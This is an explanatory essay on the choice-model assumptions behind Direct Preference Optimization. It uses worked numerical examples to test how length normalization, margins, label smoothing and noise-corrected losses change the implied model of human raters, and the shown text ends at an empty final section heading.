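# Do fixes to preference losses such as length normalization, margins and label smoothing keep a coherent model of human choice?

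## What does a preference loss assume about the person who chooses?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then to imitate good answers to requests. Most then train it on human preferences. People, usually called raters, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable.

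A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The winning response suggests a polite apology and a new date. The losing one tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The pair does not show how much better the winner was, or whether another rater would have agreed.

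The older way to learn from such pairs has two stages. Developers fit a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) merged the two stages into one formula that trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Their method, DPO, is the standard example of a direct alignment loss. A "loss" is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, and "direct" means there is no separate reward model.

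Practitioners often change DPO's loss by dividing by response length, subtracting a margin or allowing for wrong labels. Many of these changes address real training failures. But the loss began as a claim about how people choose between two options, and a changed loss may make a different claim about people, or one that no chooser could satisfy. The change may also affect what the trained model maximizes.

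### From rewards to choices

Raters often disagree. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare machine-written summaries, two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time in one comparison of systems and 87% of the time in another, where one system was much weaker. So a formula for raters' behavior, called a choice model, has to give the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other, and that probability has to depend on how far apart the two are in quality.

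DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Chess ratings rest on the same arithmetic. Give each response y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward. The probability that a rater picks response a over response b is then

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

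where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Put another way, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal the difference of the two rewards.

Suppose the polite reply to the student has reward 1 and the blunt one reward 0. The gap is 1, and σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 will pick the polite reply. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change this rate, because it depends only on the difference between them. If a third, rude reply has reward −1, the model predicts that raters will prefer the blunt reply to it 73% of the time and the polite reply, with a gap of 2, 88% of the time. Any two of the three rates determine the third, so the model can be tested against the choices of real raters, which may or may not fit it.

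The agreement figures indicate the rough size of the reward gaps. If two raters choose independently and each picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 65% then corresponds to p ≈ 0.77 and a reward gap of about 1.2, and agreement of 87% to p ≈ 0.93 and a gap of about 2.6. This treats every pair within a match-up as equally hard, which is surely false, but gaps of one to three units are the right order of magnitude.

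Economists derive the same curve from an account of noise. In a random-utility model, a rater's impression of a response is its reward plus a random term, r(x, y) + ε(y), and the rater picks whichever impression is higher. The random term can stand for inattention, or for a detail that happened to please one reader. Let the two random terms be independent, each following the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). Bradley-Terry then follows exactly, and the calculation is short. Write Δ for r(x, a) − r(x, b). If a's noise equals t, then a wins whenever b's noise falls below t + Δ, an event with probability exp(−e^(−t)·e^(−Δ)). Averaging over t, with the substitution s = e^(−t), gives

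∫₀^∞ exp(−s(1 + e^(−Δ))) ds = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ).

More generally, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables with the same scale has a logistic distribution, a result listed in course notes from EPFL.

Train (2003), in *Logit*, traces how the two accounts came together. In 1959 Luce derived the formula from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Marley then showed that Gumbel noise produces the formula, and in 1974 McFadden proved the converse, that the formula requires Gumbel noise. The converse is weaker when the data contain only pairs, because they constrain only the difference between the two noise terms, which must be logistic.

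*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that a different noise distribution gives a different curve, and therefore a different loss. The choice of distribution hardly matters for close pairs. At a gap of 1, raters pick the better response 73% of the time under Bradley-Terry and 71% of the time under normally distributed noise with the same variance. The difference is large at a gap of 6, where a rater with Gumbel noise picks the worse response about once in 400 choices and a rater with normal noise about once in 2,100. Bradley-Terry therefore includes a claim about how often people make gross errors, though researchers adopted it for other reasons. Train attributes the formula's popularity to its closed form and ease of interpretation.

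The model also assumes that the rater never declines to choose, a restriction that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to remove in *DPO Unchained*. It describes a single rater, or a crowd of identical ones. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each rater a separate utility function, and notes that the standard pipeline pools everybody's labels and fits one reward to them. The same paper gives the Gumbel noise a scale τ, which turns the choice probability into σ(Δ/τ), so the curve is flatter for a noisier rater.

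### From choices to a trained model

To apply this to language models, Rafailov and colleagues had to specify what the trained model should maximize. The model in training is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The derivation then takes three steps, and Lambert works through the algebra line by line in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

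The starting point is an objective that rewards good responses and charges for change. For each prompt, the policy should maximize

average of r(x, y) over responses y from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and β sets its price. Both terms are averages under π, so they combine into one: −β times the average of log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β))]. The denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution q, and the objective becomes −β·KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x). Only the KL term involves the policy, and it is smallest when π equals q. The best policy is therefore

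π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose the polite, blunt and rude replies to the student, with rewards 1, 0 and −1, are the only possible ones. Suppose also that the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and that β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first probability by e² ≈ 7.39, leaves the second unchanged and multiplies the third by e^(−2) ≈ 0.14. After division by Z ≈ 1.93, the polite reply has probability 0.76, the blunt one 0.21 and the rude one 0.03.

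In the second step one takes logarithms and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, a score computed from the policy's probabilities. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.67, −0.33 and −1.33. Each is below the true reward by β log Z, which is 0.33 here. For a real model, nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible response.

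Bradley-Terry makes the computation unnecessary, and this is the third step. The choice probability depends only on the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is the reward gap between the winner y_w and the loser y_l,

Δ = β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)),

and the DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(Δ), the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry gives to the recorded choice. The cancellation costs nothing of substance. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a term depending on the prompt imply the same choices and the same best policy. Comparisons could never settle that term anyway. As Zeng and colleagues note, the reward becomes unique only once somebody fixes its value for one reference response.

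Given enough data, minimizing the loss recovers the right gap. If 73% of raters prefer the polite reply to the blunt one, the average loss on that comparison is −0.73 log σ(Δ) − 0.27 log σ(−Δ). This is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.73, which gives Δ = 1, the true difference in reward. Training starts at Δ = 0, where the policy and reference are the same and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If each pair has only one label, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as Δ grows, so recovering the right gap depends on the model giving similar pairs similar gaps. The loss also constrains only the gap. Lambert points out that the winner's probability can fall during training, as long as the loser's falls faster.

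### Two assumptions in one formula

DPO thus assumes that raters' labels follow Bradley-Terry for some reward, and that the policy should maximize that same reward minus a KL penalty. The two assumptions are easy to confuse because both lead to exponentials of the reward, but Zeng and colleagues keep them separate. The exponentials in the choice model come from Gumbel noise in the rater's impressions, while those in the best policy come from the KL penalty for departing from the reference. For a given reward, then, changing the noise distribution would change only the choice curve, and changing the penalty would change only the best policy.

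A fix can therefore change either the assumption about the rater or the assumption about what the policy should maximize. If a data-entry fault reverses one label in ten, for example, even a vastly better response is labeled the winner only 90% of the time. Bradley-Terry can't produce that ceiling, because its win probability approaches 100% as the reward gap grows. Correcting for the fault changes the assumption about the rater but not what the policy should maximize. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) changes the other assumption. It keeps Bradley-Terry raters with reward r but has the policy maximize r minus a penalty for each token.

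The assumptions also interact in the constant β. If raters have noise of scale τ, minimizing the DPO loss recovers gaps of Δ/τ instead of Δ, so the trained policy is the one that a KL coefficient of βτ would produce with gaps of Δ. With τ = 2, the polite reply in the example ends at probability 0.50 instead of 0.76. Noisier raters therefore keep the policy closer to its reference, whatever the developer intended β to do, and one cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether the noise is large or the differences in quality are small.

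Zhou and colleagues argue for more freedom than this account suggests. They prove that any strictly increasing loss curve can be paired with any choice curve from a broad family, which includes raters who sometimes abstain, and they place margins and length normalization within this framework. This standard is permissive. A fix that meets it is consistent with some model of choice, but not necessarily Bradley-Terry, and the policy may maximize a different reward from the one the raters had.

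### Why length enters

Raters compare whole responses, while a language model assigns probability token by token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … , with one term per token.

The log-ratio inside the implicit reward is likewise a sum of token-level log-ratios, so length multiplies the average change per token. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 relative to the reference, and β is 0.1. A 50-token response then has an implicit reward of 0.25 and a 200-token response has 1.0. The gap of 0.75 implies a 68% chance that a rater picks the longer one, even though every token in both responses gained the same amount. If every token had instead lost 0.05, the shorter response would lead by 0.75.

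This is consistent with the derivation. At the optimum, the summed log-ratio equals r/β minus a constant for a response of any length, so a longer response with the same reward has smaller shifts per token. But the optimum is hard to reach with finite data and a network that shares its parameters across all responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and Park and colleagues found that DPO-trained models wrote longer answers, on average, than either the preferred or the rejected answers in their training data. How much of that extra length comes from the raters' own preference for long answers is a separate question.

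Losses that drop the reference policy have a cruder version of the problem, because longer responses start with lower scores. At an average log-probability of −1 per token, a 50-token response scores −50 and a 200-token response scores −200 before any training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) observe in *SimPO* that when the winner is the longer response, a loss on these sums forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences. Dividing by the reference policy's probability removes the initial difference, since every log-ratio starts at zero.

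### The patches in formulas

The table below gives the main fixes in a common notation. Let s_w and s_l be the log-ratios of policy to reference probability for the winner and the loser, n_w and n_l their lengths in tokens, and Δ = β(s_w − s_l) as before. The last column gives the value of each loss for one invented pair with β = 0.1, s_w = 6, s_l = −4, n_w = 120 and n_l = 80, so Δ = 1.

Length normalization divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens. The table shows the version from *Rainbow PO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which keeps the reference policy. SimPO, introduced by Meng and colleagues, drops the reference, averages the policy's log-probability over tokens and subtracts a margin. Averages are much smaller than sums, so β has to be larger. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5, while Park and colleagues ran ordinary DPO at 0.05 to 0.5. At β = 0.1,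 the normalized gap for the invented pair is only 0.01, so the loss is still close to its starting value.

The table follows Park and colleagues on the sign of the length penalty. In their derivation, the policy maximizes r − αn, so the raters' reward r equals the implicit reward plus αn, up to the usual constant, and the penalty enters the loss with a plus sign. Zhao and colleagues define a penalized implicit reward with a minus sign. Putting that reward directly into the loss would reverse the sign of the penalty term.

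A margin γ is the amount by which the winner's implicit reward should exceed the loser's. The last two fixes address wrong labels. Both use a flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the rater's true choice. Label smoothing, which gives conservative DPO, puts weight ε on the reversed label. The noise correction in robust DPO subtracts the reversed label's loss and rescales, so that the average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. This correction requires ε to be below one half.

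| Patch | Loss on one pair | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | −log σ(Δ) | – | 0.31 |
| Length normalization | −log σ(β·s_w/n_w − β·s_l/n_l) | – | 0.69 |
| Length penalty | −log σ(Δ + α(n_w − n_l)) | α = 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Margin | −log σ(Δ − γ) | γ = 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Label smoothing (conservative DPO) | −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) | ε = 0.1 | 0.41 |
| Noise correction (robust DPO) | [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε) | ε = 0.1 | 0.19 |

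## How can we tell whether a changed loss still describes choices?

The losses in the table all consist of −log σ terms. In DPO, the expression inside σ is the log-odds that a rater picks the winner. In a changed loss it may not be, because choice probabilities have to meet conditions that an arbitrary expression can violate.

Four tests help to sort the fixes, and a fix can pass one and fail another. The link test identifies which curve from reward gaps to choice probabilities a loss actually fits. The score test checks whether the fitted log-odds can come from one score per response. The timing test checks whether a correction uses only facts available before the rater chose. The target test identifies what the trained policy ends up maximizing.

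### The link test

Consider two responses to the same prompt, a and b. Let p be the probability that a rater picks a, and let Δ be the implicit reward of a minus that of b. Suppose the loss on a recorded pair is a decreasing function ψ of the winner's lead. It is then ψ(Δ) when a wins and ψ(−Δ) when b wins, and on average it is

p·ψ(Δ) + (1 − p)·ψ(−Δ).

If the policy can give this pair any gap at all, training on unlimited data settles where the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. There p·ψ′(Δ) = (1 − p)·ψ′(−Δ), or

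p/(1 − p) = ψ′(−Δ)/ψ′(Δ).

This is the implied link. The right-hand side contains nothing but ψ, so whoever picks the loss curve has also picked the choice curve.

DPO's loss, ψ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), provides a check. Its derivative is ψ′(Δ) = −σ(−Δ), so the ratio ψ′(−Δ)/ψ′(Δ) is σ(Δ)/σ(−Δ) = e^Δ. The log-odds therefore equal the gap Δ, which matches the Bradley-Terry model DPO assumes.

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) proved the formula for binary prediction in general. It also showed that converting fitted gaps to probabilities through any other curve is inconsistent, except where flat stretches of the loss leave the curve undetermined. One of its examples is the exponential loss e^(−Δ), used in boosting. For this loss, the ratio is e^(2Δ), so p = σ(2Δ). The choice model is still Bradley-Terry, but a preference of 73% produces a gap of 0.5 instead of 1.

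The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), discards more information about preferences. If the share p of raters who prefer a response is between one half and one, the average loss is lowest when the gap Δ is 1. Training therefore gives the same gap to a response that 51% of raters prefer and to one that 99% prefer, and the gap shows which response is better but not by how much.

Replacing Δ with −Δ inverts the ratio, so an implied link always gives a probability of one half when the gap is zero. For example, a loss of this form cannot represent a rater who favors the response on the left of the screen unless we add a term for position.

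Assuming the wrong link between rewards and choice probabilities can harm training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) notes that a suitable loss recovers choice probabilities, but that recovering the rewards also requires knowing the link. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports that, in two control environments, an online version of DPO trained slowly or unstably when preferences followed a link other than Bradley-Terry, and its final policy was worse than under Bradley-Terry preferences. The mismatch also hurt a method that trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. A method that relied mainly on the sign of the difference in value still learned sensible behavior.

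A loss that passes the link test can still fail in practice, because the derivation assumes that each pair's gap can be set independently, while real networks share parameters across pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the general point that consistency over all possible functions does not guarantee consistency over a restricted class such as neural networks. Failing the test is more informative, because neither more data nor a larger network will fix the link.

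### The score test

Bradley-Terry log-odds are differences between scores, and such differences have to add up. Write f(a, b) for the log-odds that raters pick a over b. The triangle-curl of three responses is the sum of the log-odds around the triangle:

f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a).

If a reward r exists, the sum is (r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)), and the terms cancel to zero. For the polite, blunt and rude replies to the student, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

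If raters instead prefer the polite reply to the rude one only 73% of the time, and the other two rates stay at 73%, the triangle-curl is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. No Bradley-Terry reward fits these rates, even though a majority ranks the three replies in a consistent order. DPO trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would learn reward gaps of about 0.69, 0.69 and 1.37, which predict rates of 66%, 66% and 80%.

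Conversely, if the sum is zero for every triple, a reward exists, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. To construct it, they take any response c as a reference point and define r(y) = f(y, c). Since f(c, a) = −f(a, c), a zero sum means f(a, b) = f(a, c) − f(b, c), which is r(a) − r(b). They call the average squared sum over random triples the triangle-curl and use it to bound how well DPO can fit. The triangle-curl is zero when the sum is zero for almost all triples.

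The same arithmetic applies to a correction that a designer adds to the log-odds. Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens. The length differences around the triangle are −100, −100 and +200, which sum to zero, so a term proportional to the difference in length is compatible with one score per response. If the designer caps the difference at 150 tokens, the sum is −50, so no score per response can produce the capped term.

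The test also works with other links. Wills and colleagues point out that one can take the gaps that any preference loss would recover without restrictions and check whether they add up. Rates of 73%, 73% and 88% fit Bradley-Terry. Under a straight-line link, p = 1/2 + Δ/2, the same rates give gaps of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which do not add up. Normally distributed noise is much harder to rule out. With that noise, the first two rates predict 89% for the third, and distinguishing 89% from 88% would take roughly 4,000 comparisons of the third pair, even if the other two rates were known exactly.

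With only two responses, any increasing link can match any choice rate, so testing the link requires a third response. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this to train a policy without knowing the link. If two sets of score gaps explain the same choices, an increasing function m converts one set into the other. In both sets, the gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). An increasing function with this property multiplies by a constant, so sufficiently varied triples determine the gaps up to scale. Kallus sets the scale by fixing how far the policy may move from its reference. His method still requires one score per response and the same link for everybody.

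### The timing test

A choice model assigns probabilities before anyone has chosen, so the probability that a wins and the probability that b wins must sum to one, or to less than one if the rater may decline. The formula can use any fact available before the choice, such as the prompt, the lengths of the two responses, or which one is on the left. If raters lean toward the left, for instance, the log-odds for the left response can be its reward minus the other response's reward, plus a constant h. The log-odds for the right response are then the negative of that, and the two probabilities still sum to one.

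The winner is not known before the rater chooses, so the probabilities of the choice cannot depend on it. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.5 from the winner's lead, whichever response wins, and the true lead of a over b is 1. If we read the shifted sigmoid inside the logarithm as a choice probability, a wins with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and b wins with probability σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18. These sum to 0.80, but they should sum to 1 because the rater has to choose one of the two. The loss does have an implied link, which can be computed from the formula above, but it differs from the shifted sigmoid.

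Weighting a pair changes its best gap if the weight depends on which response won. For example, if a designer doubles the weight of every record in which the longer response won, raters who are evenly split will look as if they prefer the longer response two to one. A weight that depends only on the prompt or the two lengths multiplies the loss for both possible outcomes equally, so the best gap for that pair taken alone stays the same.

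### The target test

Here the idealization is again unlimited data and a perfect fit. Suppose a patch adds a term c(y) to the implicit reward of each response before the comparison, and that the link is logistic. The fit then makes β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(y) equal to the raters' reward r(x, y) plus a constant. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − c(y))/β),

which is the policy that maximizes r − c minus the KL penalty. With c(y) = αn, this is the length penalty of Park and colleagues. A term for screen position has a different effect, because it belongs to the comparison and not to either response. It improves the description of the rater, and the policy maximizes r alone.

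Changing the link can also change the target. The exponential loss halves every reward gap, so the policy maximizes the right reward but with a KL coefficient of 2β. Doubling the scale of the raters' noise has the same effect under DPO. Kallus also covers replacing KL with another divergence. This replaces the exponential in the best policy with a different increasing function of the reward, so responses with higher reward still gain the most relative to the reference, though by different amounts.

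When raters disagree and no single reward fits them all, the loss influences which compromise the policy is trained toward. *Differential Voting* (2026) treats training on pooled labels as a form of voting and constructs losses whose optima match classical voting rules, to the extent that the model can represent the winning ranking. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that even ordinary DPO matches the older reinforcement-learning method only under certain conditions, and proposes explicit constraints that enforce the recorded preference.

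### A theorem that pairs any loss with any chooser

The pairing theorem of Zhou and colleagues seems to make the link test unnecessary. They conclude from it that a designer can pick a loss curve without thinking about human choice. Their argument depends on the idea of a proper loss.

A forecaster states a probability q that a will win, when the true probability is p. The penalty is ℓ₁(q) if a wins and ℓ₀(q) if a loses. These two functions, called partial losses, form a proper loss if an honest forecast, q = p, minimizes the expected penalty p·ℓ₁(q) + (1 − p)·ℓ₀(q). The loss is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The penalties −log q and −log(1 − q) form a strictly proper loss, which DPO uses with the forecast q = σ(Δ). The penalties 1 − q and q do not form a proper loss. If p is 0.73, their expected value is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to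 be certain that a will win.

Honesty can be optimal for every p only if the partial losses fit together. Setting the derivative to zero at q = p gives

p·ℓ₁′(p) = −(1 − p)·ℓ₀′(p).

Once somebody has chosen one partial loss, this equation determines the other, apart from a constant.

Zhou and colleagues first use proper losses to generalize the KL penalty. They require that a trained policy be the best starting point for its own next round of training, whatever the rewards. This restricts the penalty to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes KL, and the awkward constant still cancels for all of them. If the proper loss behind the penalty may depend only on the probability of the response that occurred, and there are more than two responses, KL is the only option.

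The paper then generalizes Bradley-Terry to raters who may abstain, using axioms adapted from a 1989 book on measurement by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. Under these axioms, raters never abstain between two copies of the same response. If they prefer a to both b and c, or both to a, and never abstain in either comparison, they also never abstain between b and c. In the paper's example, which is a request for an indoor activity in Seoul in July, people who prefer both the zoo and a maze to the library will not refuse to choose between the zoo and the maze. Finally, if raters prefer one response to another but sometimes abstain between them, a chain of intermediate responses links the two, and raters always choose between neighboring responses in the chain.

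The last axiom, monotonicity, is the main constraint. If raters favor a over b at least as strongly as d over e, and b over c at least as strongly as e over g, they must favor a over c at least as strongly as d over g. Suppose they pick the polite reply over the blunt one 73% of the time, and the blunt one over the rude one equally often. They must then pick the polite reply over the rude one at least 73% of the time, so a rate of 70% would violate monotonicity.

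From these axioms Zhou and colleagues derive a utility u and a strictly increasing curve F such that

P(a beats b) = F(u(a) − u(b)), with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

If the probabilities of picking each response add up to less than one, the remainder is the rate of abstention. For example, F(z) = 0.8·σ(z) could be the probability of picking a response that scores z higher than the other. When the scores differ by 1, raters pick the better response 58% of the time and the worse one 22% of the time, and they abstain the remaining 20%. Choices still depend on one score per response.

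The axioms are a less natural basis for Bradley-Terry than they appear to be. To avoid assuming a continuum of responses, they also cover coin tosses between responses, and the chance that a toss beats a response c is the average of the chances that its two outcomes beat c. Under Bradley-Terry, a fair toss between responses with rewards 4 and −4 would then beat a response with reward 0 half the time and a response with reward 2 about 44% of the time. An ordinary response that ties with reward 0 would beat reward 2 only 12% of the time, so no single utility describes the toss, and monotonicity fails. The theorem shows that the axioms imply the formula, not the converse, so σ can still serve as F.

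The main theorem is that, for any strictly decreasing loss curve ψ(Δ) and any strictly increasing F, there is a strictly proper loss that has ψ as one of its two partial losses once F has turned gaps into forecasts. (In the paper, ψ is written as an increasing function of −Δ, which is equivalent.) The proof constructs this loss by taking ψ as the partial loss when a loses, rewriting it as a function of the forecast, and obtaining the partial loss when a wins from the derivative condition.

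### What the theorem guarantees

We can work out the construction by hand for the exponential loss and Bradley-Terry raters. When raters reject a, the loss is e^Δ, which equals q/(1 − q) for q = σ(Δ). The derivative condition then makes the loss when they choose a equal to log((1 − q)/q), or −Δ, which is linear. If raters choose a with probability p = 0.73, the expected loss is −0.73Δ + 0.27e^Δ. It is lowest at Δ ≈ 1, which gives the correct forecast, σ(1) ≈ 0.73, consistent with the theorem.

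But nobody trains with that loss. Each record lists the winner and the loser, and training always applies the same ψ to the winner's lead. The loss is therefore e^(−Δ) when a wins and e^Δ when a loses, and the straight line is never used. The expected loss is 0.73e^(−Δ) + 0.27e^Δ, which is lowest at Δ ≈ 0.5. Since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, the model predicts that 62% of raters will pick a response that 73% of them actually pick.

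The theorem establishes that a suitable second partial loss exists, but training uses a mirror image of the first. The two coincide only if the proper loss is symmetric, meaning ℓ₁(q) = ℓ₀(1 − q) up to a constant. For a given ψ, only one choice curve, the implied link, meets this condition. Zhou and colleagues describe DPO as a symmetric case, so the problem does not arise there. In other cases, a designer who wanted the theorem's guarantee would have to train with both partial losses and would need a rule, fixed before the choice, for which response counts as a.

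A weaker guarantee holds for any strictly decreasing ψ: the loss gets the direction of a single pair right. If p exceeds one half, changing a gap from −Δ to +Δ lowers the average loss by (2p − 1)·(ψ(−Δ) − ψ(Δ)), which is positive for positive Δ, so the minimum cannot lie on the wrong side. This is enough to rank two responses, but a policy's probabilities also depend on the sizes of the gaps.

Zhou and colleagues stress that their theorem permits non-convex losses, and they tested one on a small Gemma 2 model. The loss equals e^(−Δ) when the gap Δ is at least log(2/K). Below that, it levels off toward a constant K, which limits the influence of badly misranked pairs. The resulting model won 53.0% of comparisons against a model trained with the plain exponential loss with K = 3, 54.5% with K = 6 and 44.6% with K = 10, averaged over two runs and scored by a language-model judge.

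By the link test, this loss implies an unusual chooser, whose odds are e^(2Δ) up to a gap of log(K/2) and stay at K²/4 for larger gaps. The choice probability therefore has a ceiling of 69%, 90% or 96% for the three values of K. Where raters agree more than the ceiling allows, the average loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. By the theorem, this loss is compatible with Bradley-Terry and every other admissible chooser, but it actually fits the chooser with this ceiling. Two runs of one small model are too few to show whether the ceiling helps.

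The same distinction applies to the paper's lemmas on margins and length normalization. Showing that a changed loss is compatible with some proper loss does not establish which choices the changed loss fits.

### Reading the losses as logic

Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024), in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, look for a logical meaning in preference losses. They treat "the model deems this response valid" as a proposition, and use the probability that the model gives to the response as the probability that the proposition is true. The probability of a logical formula is then the total weight of the true-or-false combinations that satisfy it, and the negative logarithm of that probability can serve as a loss. Their procedure works in the opposite direction, starting from an existing loss and recovering a formula.

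CPO is a loss that compares the winner's and loser's probabilities without a reference policy. Its core formula is that if the loser is valid under the model, so is the winner. ORPO compares odds instead of probabilities but has the same core formula. CPO counts the cases in which at least one response is valid, while ORPO counts only those in which exactly one is. If the winner has probability 0.2 and the loser 0.1, CPO weighs 0.2 against 0.1 and gives the winner 67%, while ORPO weighs 0.2 × 0.9 against 0.1 × 0.8 and gives it 69%.

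DPO's formula combines two conditions. If the winner is valid under the reference policy and the loser is valid under the trained model, the winner should also be valid under the trained model. And if the winner is valid under the reference policy but the loser is not, the loser should not be valid under the trained model. Richardson and colleagues find these conditions sensible, but they consider the formula's added restriction on which cases count hard to justify from first principles.

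This analysis cannot replace the link test, because it sets aside the loss curve, β and length normalization. Richardson and colleagues prove that DPO's formula also describes IPO, which puts a squared loss on the same log-ratios, and that CPO's formula describes SLiC, which uses a hinge. The implied links are very different, since the squared loss has a straight-line link and the hinge does not determine one. Two losses can therefore have the same logic and describe quite different raters. The logic is better suited to comparing the terms inside the curve and finding new ones. Richardson and colleagues calculate that up to 4.3 billion losses can be defined from the four probabilities DPO uses. In a small trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best of four new losses won 52% of comparisons against CPO.

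The paper's treatment of SimPO is relevant to the score and timing tests. Richardson and colleagues rewrite SimPO's margin γ as a log-ratio from an invented reference policy that always gives the winner e^γ times the loser's probability, which gives SimPO the same logical form as DPO. They note that such a reference exists only if the data contain no transitive triples and no cycles. If raters prefer a polite reply to a blunt one, the blunt one to a rude one, and the polite one to the rude one, all three log-ratios would have to equal γ. But the first two must add up to the third, which would make it 2γ. If different raters label even one pair in opposite ways, they create a cycle of length two, which would require γ = −γ.

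## Does unmodified DPO describe human choice?

DPO passes all four tests by construction. Its link function is logistic, it gives each response one score, it uses nothing that depends on which response won, and its policy maximizes the reward that raters respond to. But raters may not behave as the loss assumes, and even if they do, a real network may be unable to represent their reward. In either case, DPO itself has defects, which should not be attributed to a patch.

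### A floor that capacity cannot lower

Suppose raters compare a detailed answer, a short answer, and a copy of the short answer with a typo. 95% prefer the short answer to its flawed copy, because the typo is the only difference. Choosing between the detailed and short answers is more a matter of taste, so 55% prefer the detailed answer to the short one and 60% prefer it to the flawed copy. The majority preferences are therefore consistent, with the detailed answer first, the short one second and the flawed copy last. The log-odds are 0.20 for detailed over short, 2.94 for short over copy, and 0.41 for detailed over copy. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two would have to add up to the third, but they add up to 3.14.

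With equal numbers of the three comparisons, a model that could set each pair's log-odds separately would reach an average loss of 0.52, while a model with one score per answer can get no lower than 0.58. The best fit of the one-score model also predicts that 59% of raters prefer the short answer to the detailed one, when most raters prefer the detailed one.

In October 2026, Wills and colleagues proved that this happens in general. They bound the excess loss, the gap between the best loss a score model can reach and the best loss without that restriction. The upper bound has two parts. The first depends on how well the network can reproduce the closest-fitting score differences, and for standard networks it shrinks to zero as the network grows. The second depends only on the raters and is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which is the average squared amount by which the log-odds fail to add up.

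The floor comes from a lower bound, which needs stronger assumptions. If all true choice rates and model predictions lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. When they lie between 5% and 95%, that is 1/2400 of the triangle-curl, a hundredth of the upper bound. So the theorem proves that a floor exists but only loosely constrains its height. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real preference data to future work.

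A score model can order responses correctly even when it cannot reach the unrestricted minimum loss. In the earlier example, where all three rates were 73%, the best score model has a loss of 0.593 against an unrestricted minimum of 0.582, yet it orders every pair as the majority does. Wills and colleagues measure ordering accuracy by how often the policy, compared with the reference policy, raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response's. The shortfall in this accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. A small excess loss therefore guarantees good orderings, but a large one can occur with good or bad orderings.

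*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO ranks responses by average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This is because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its observed average. The short answer averages 70%, the detailed one 57.5% and the copy 22.5%. The short answer ranks first because it beats its flawed copy so often.

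### Raters who want different things

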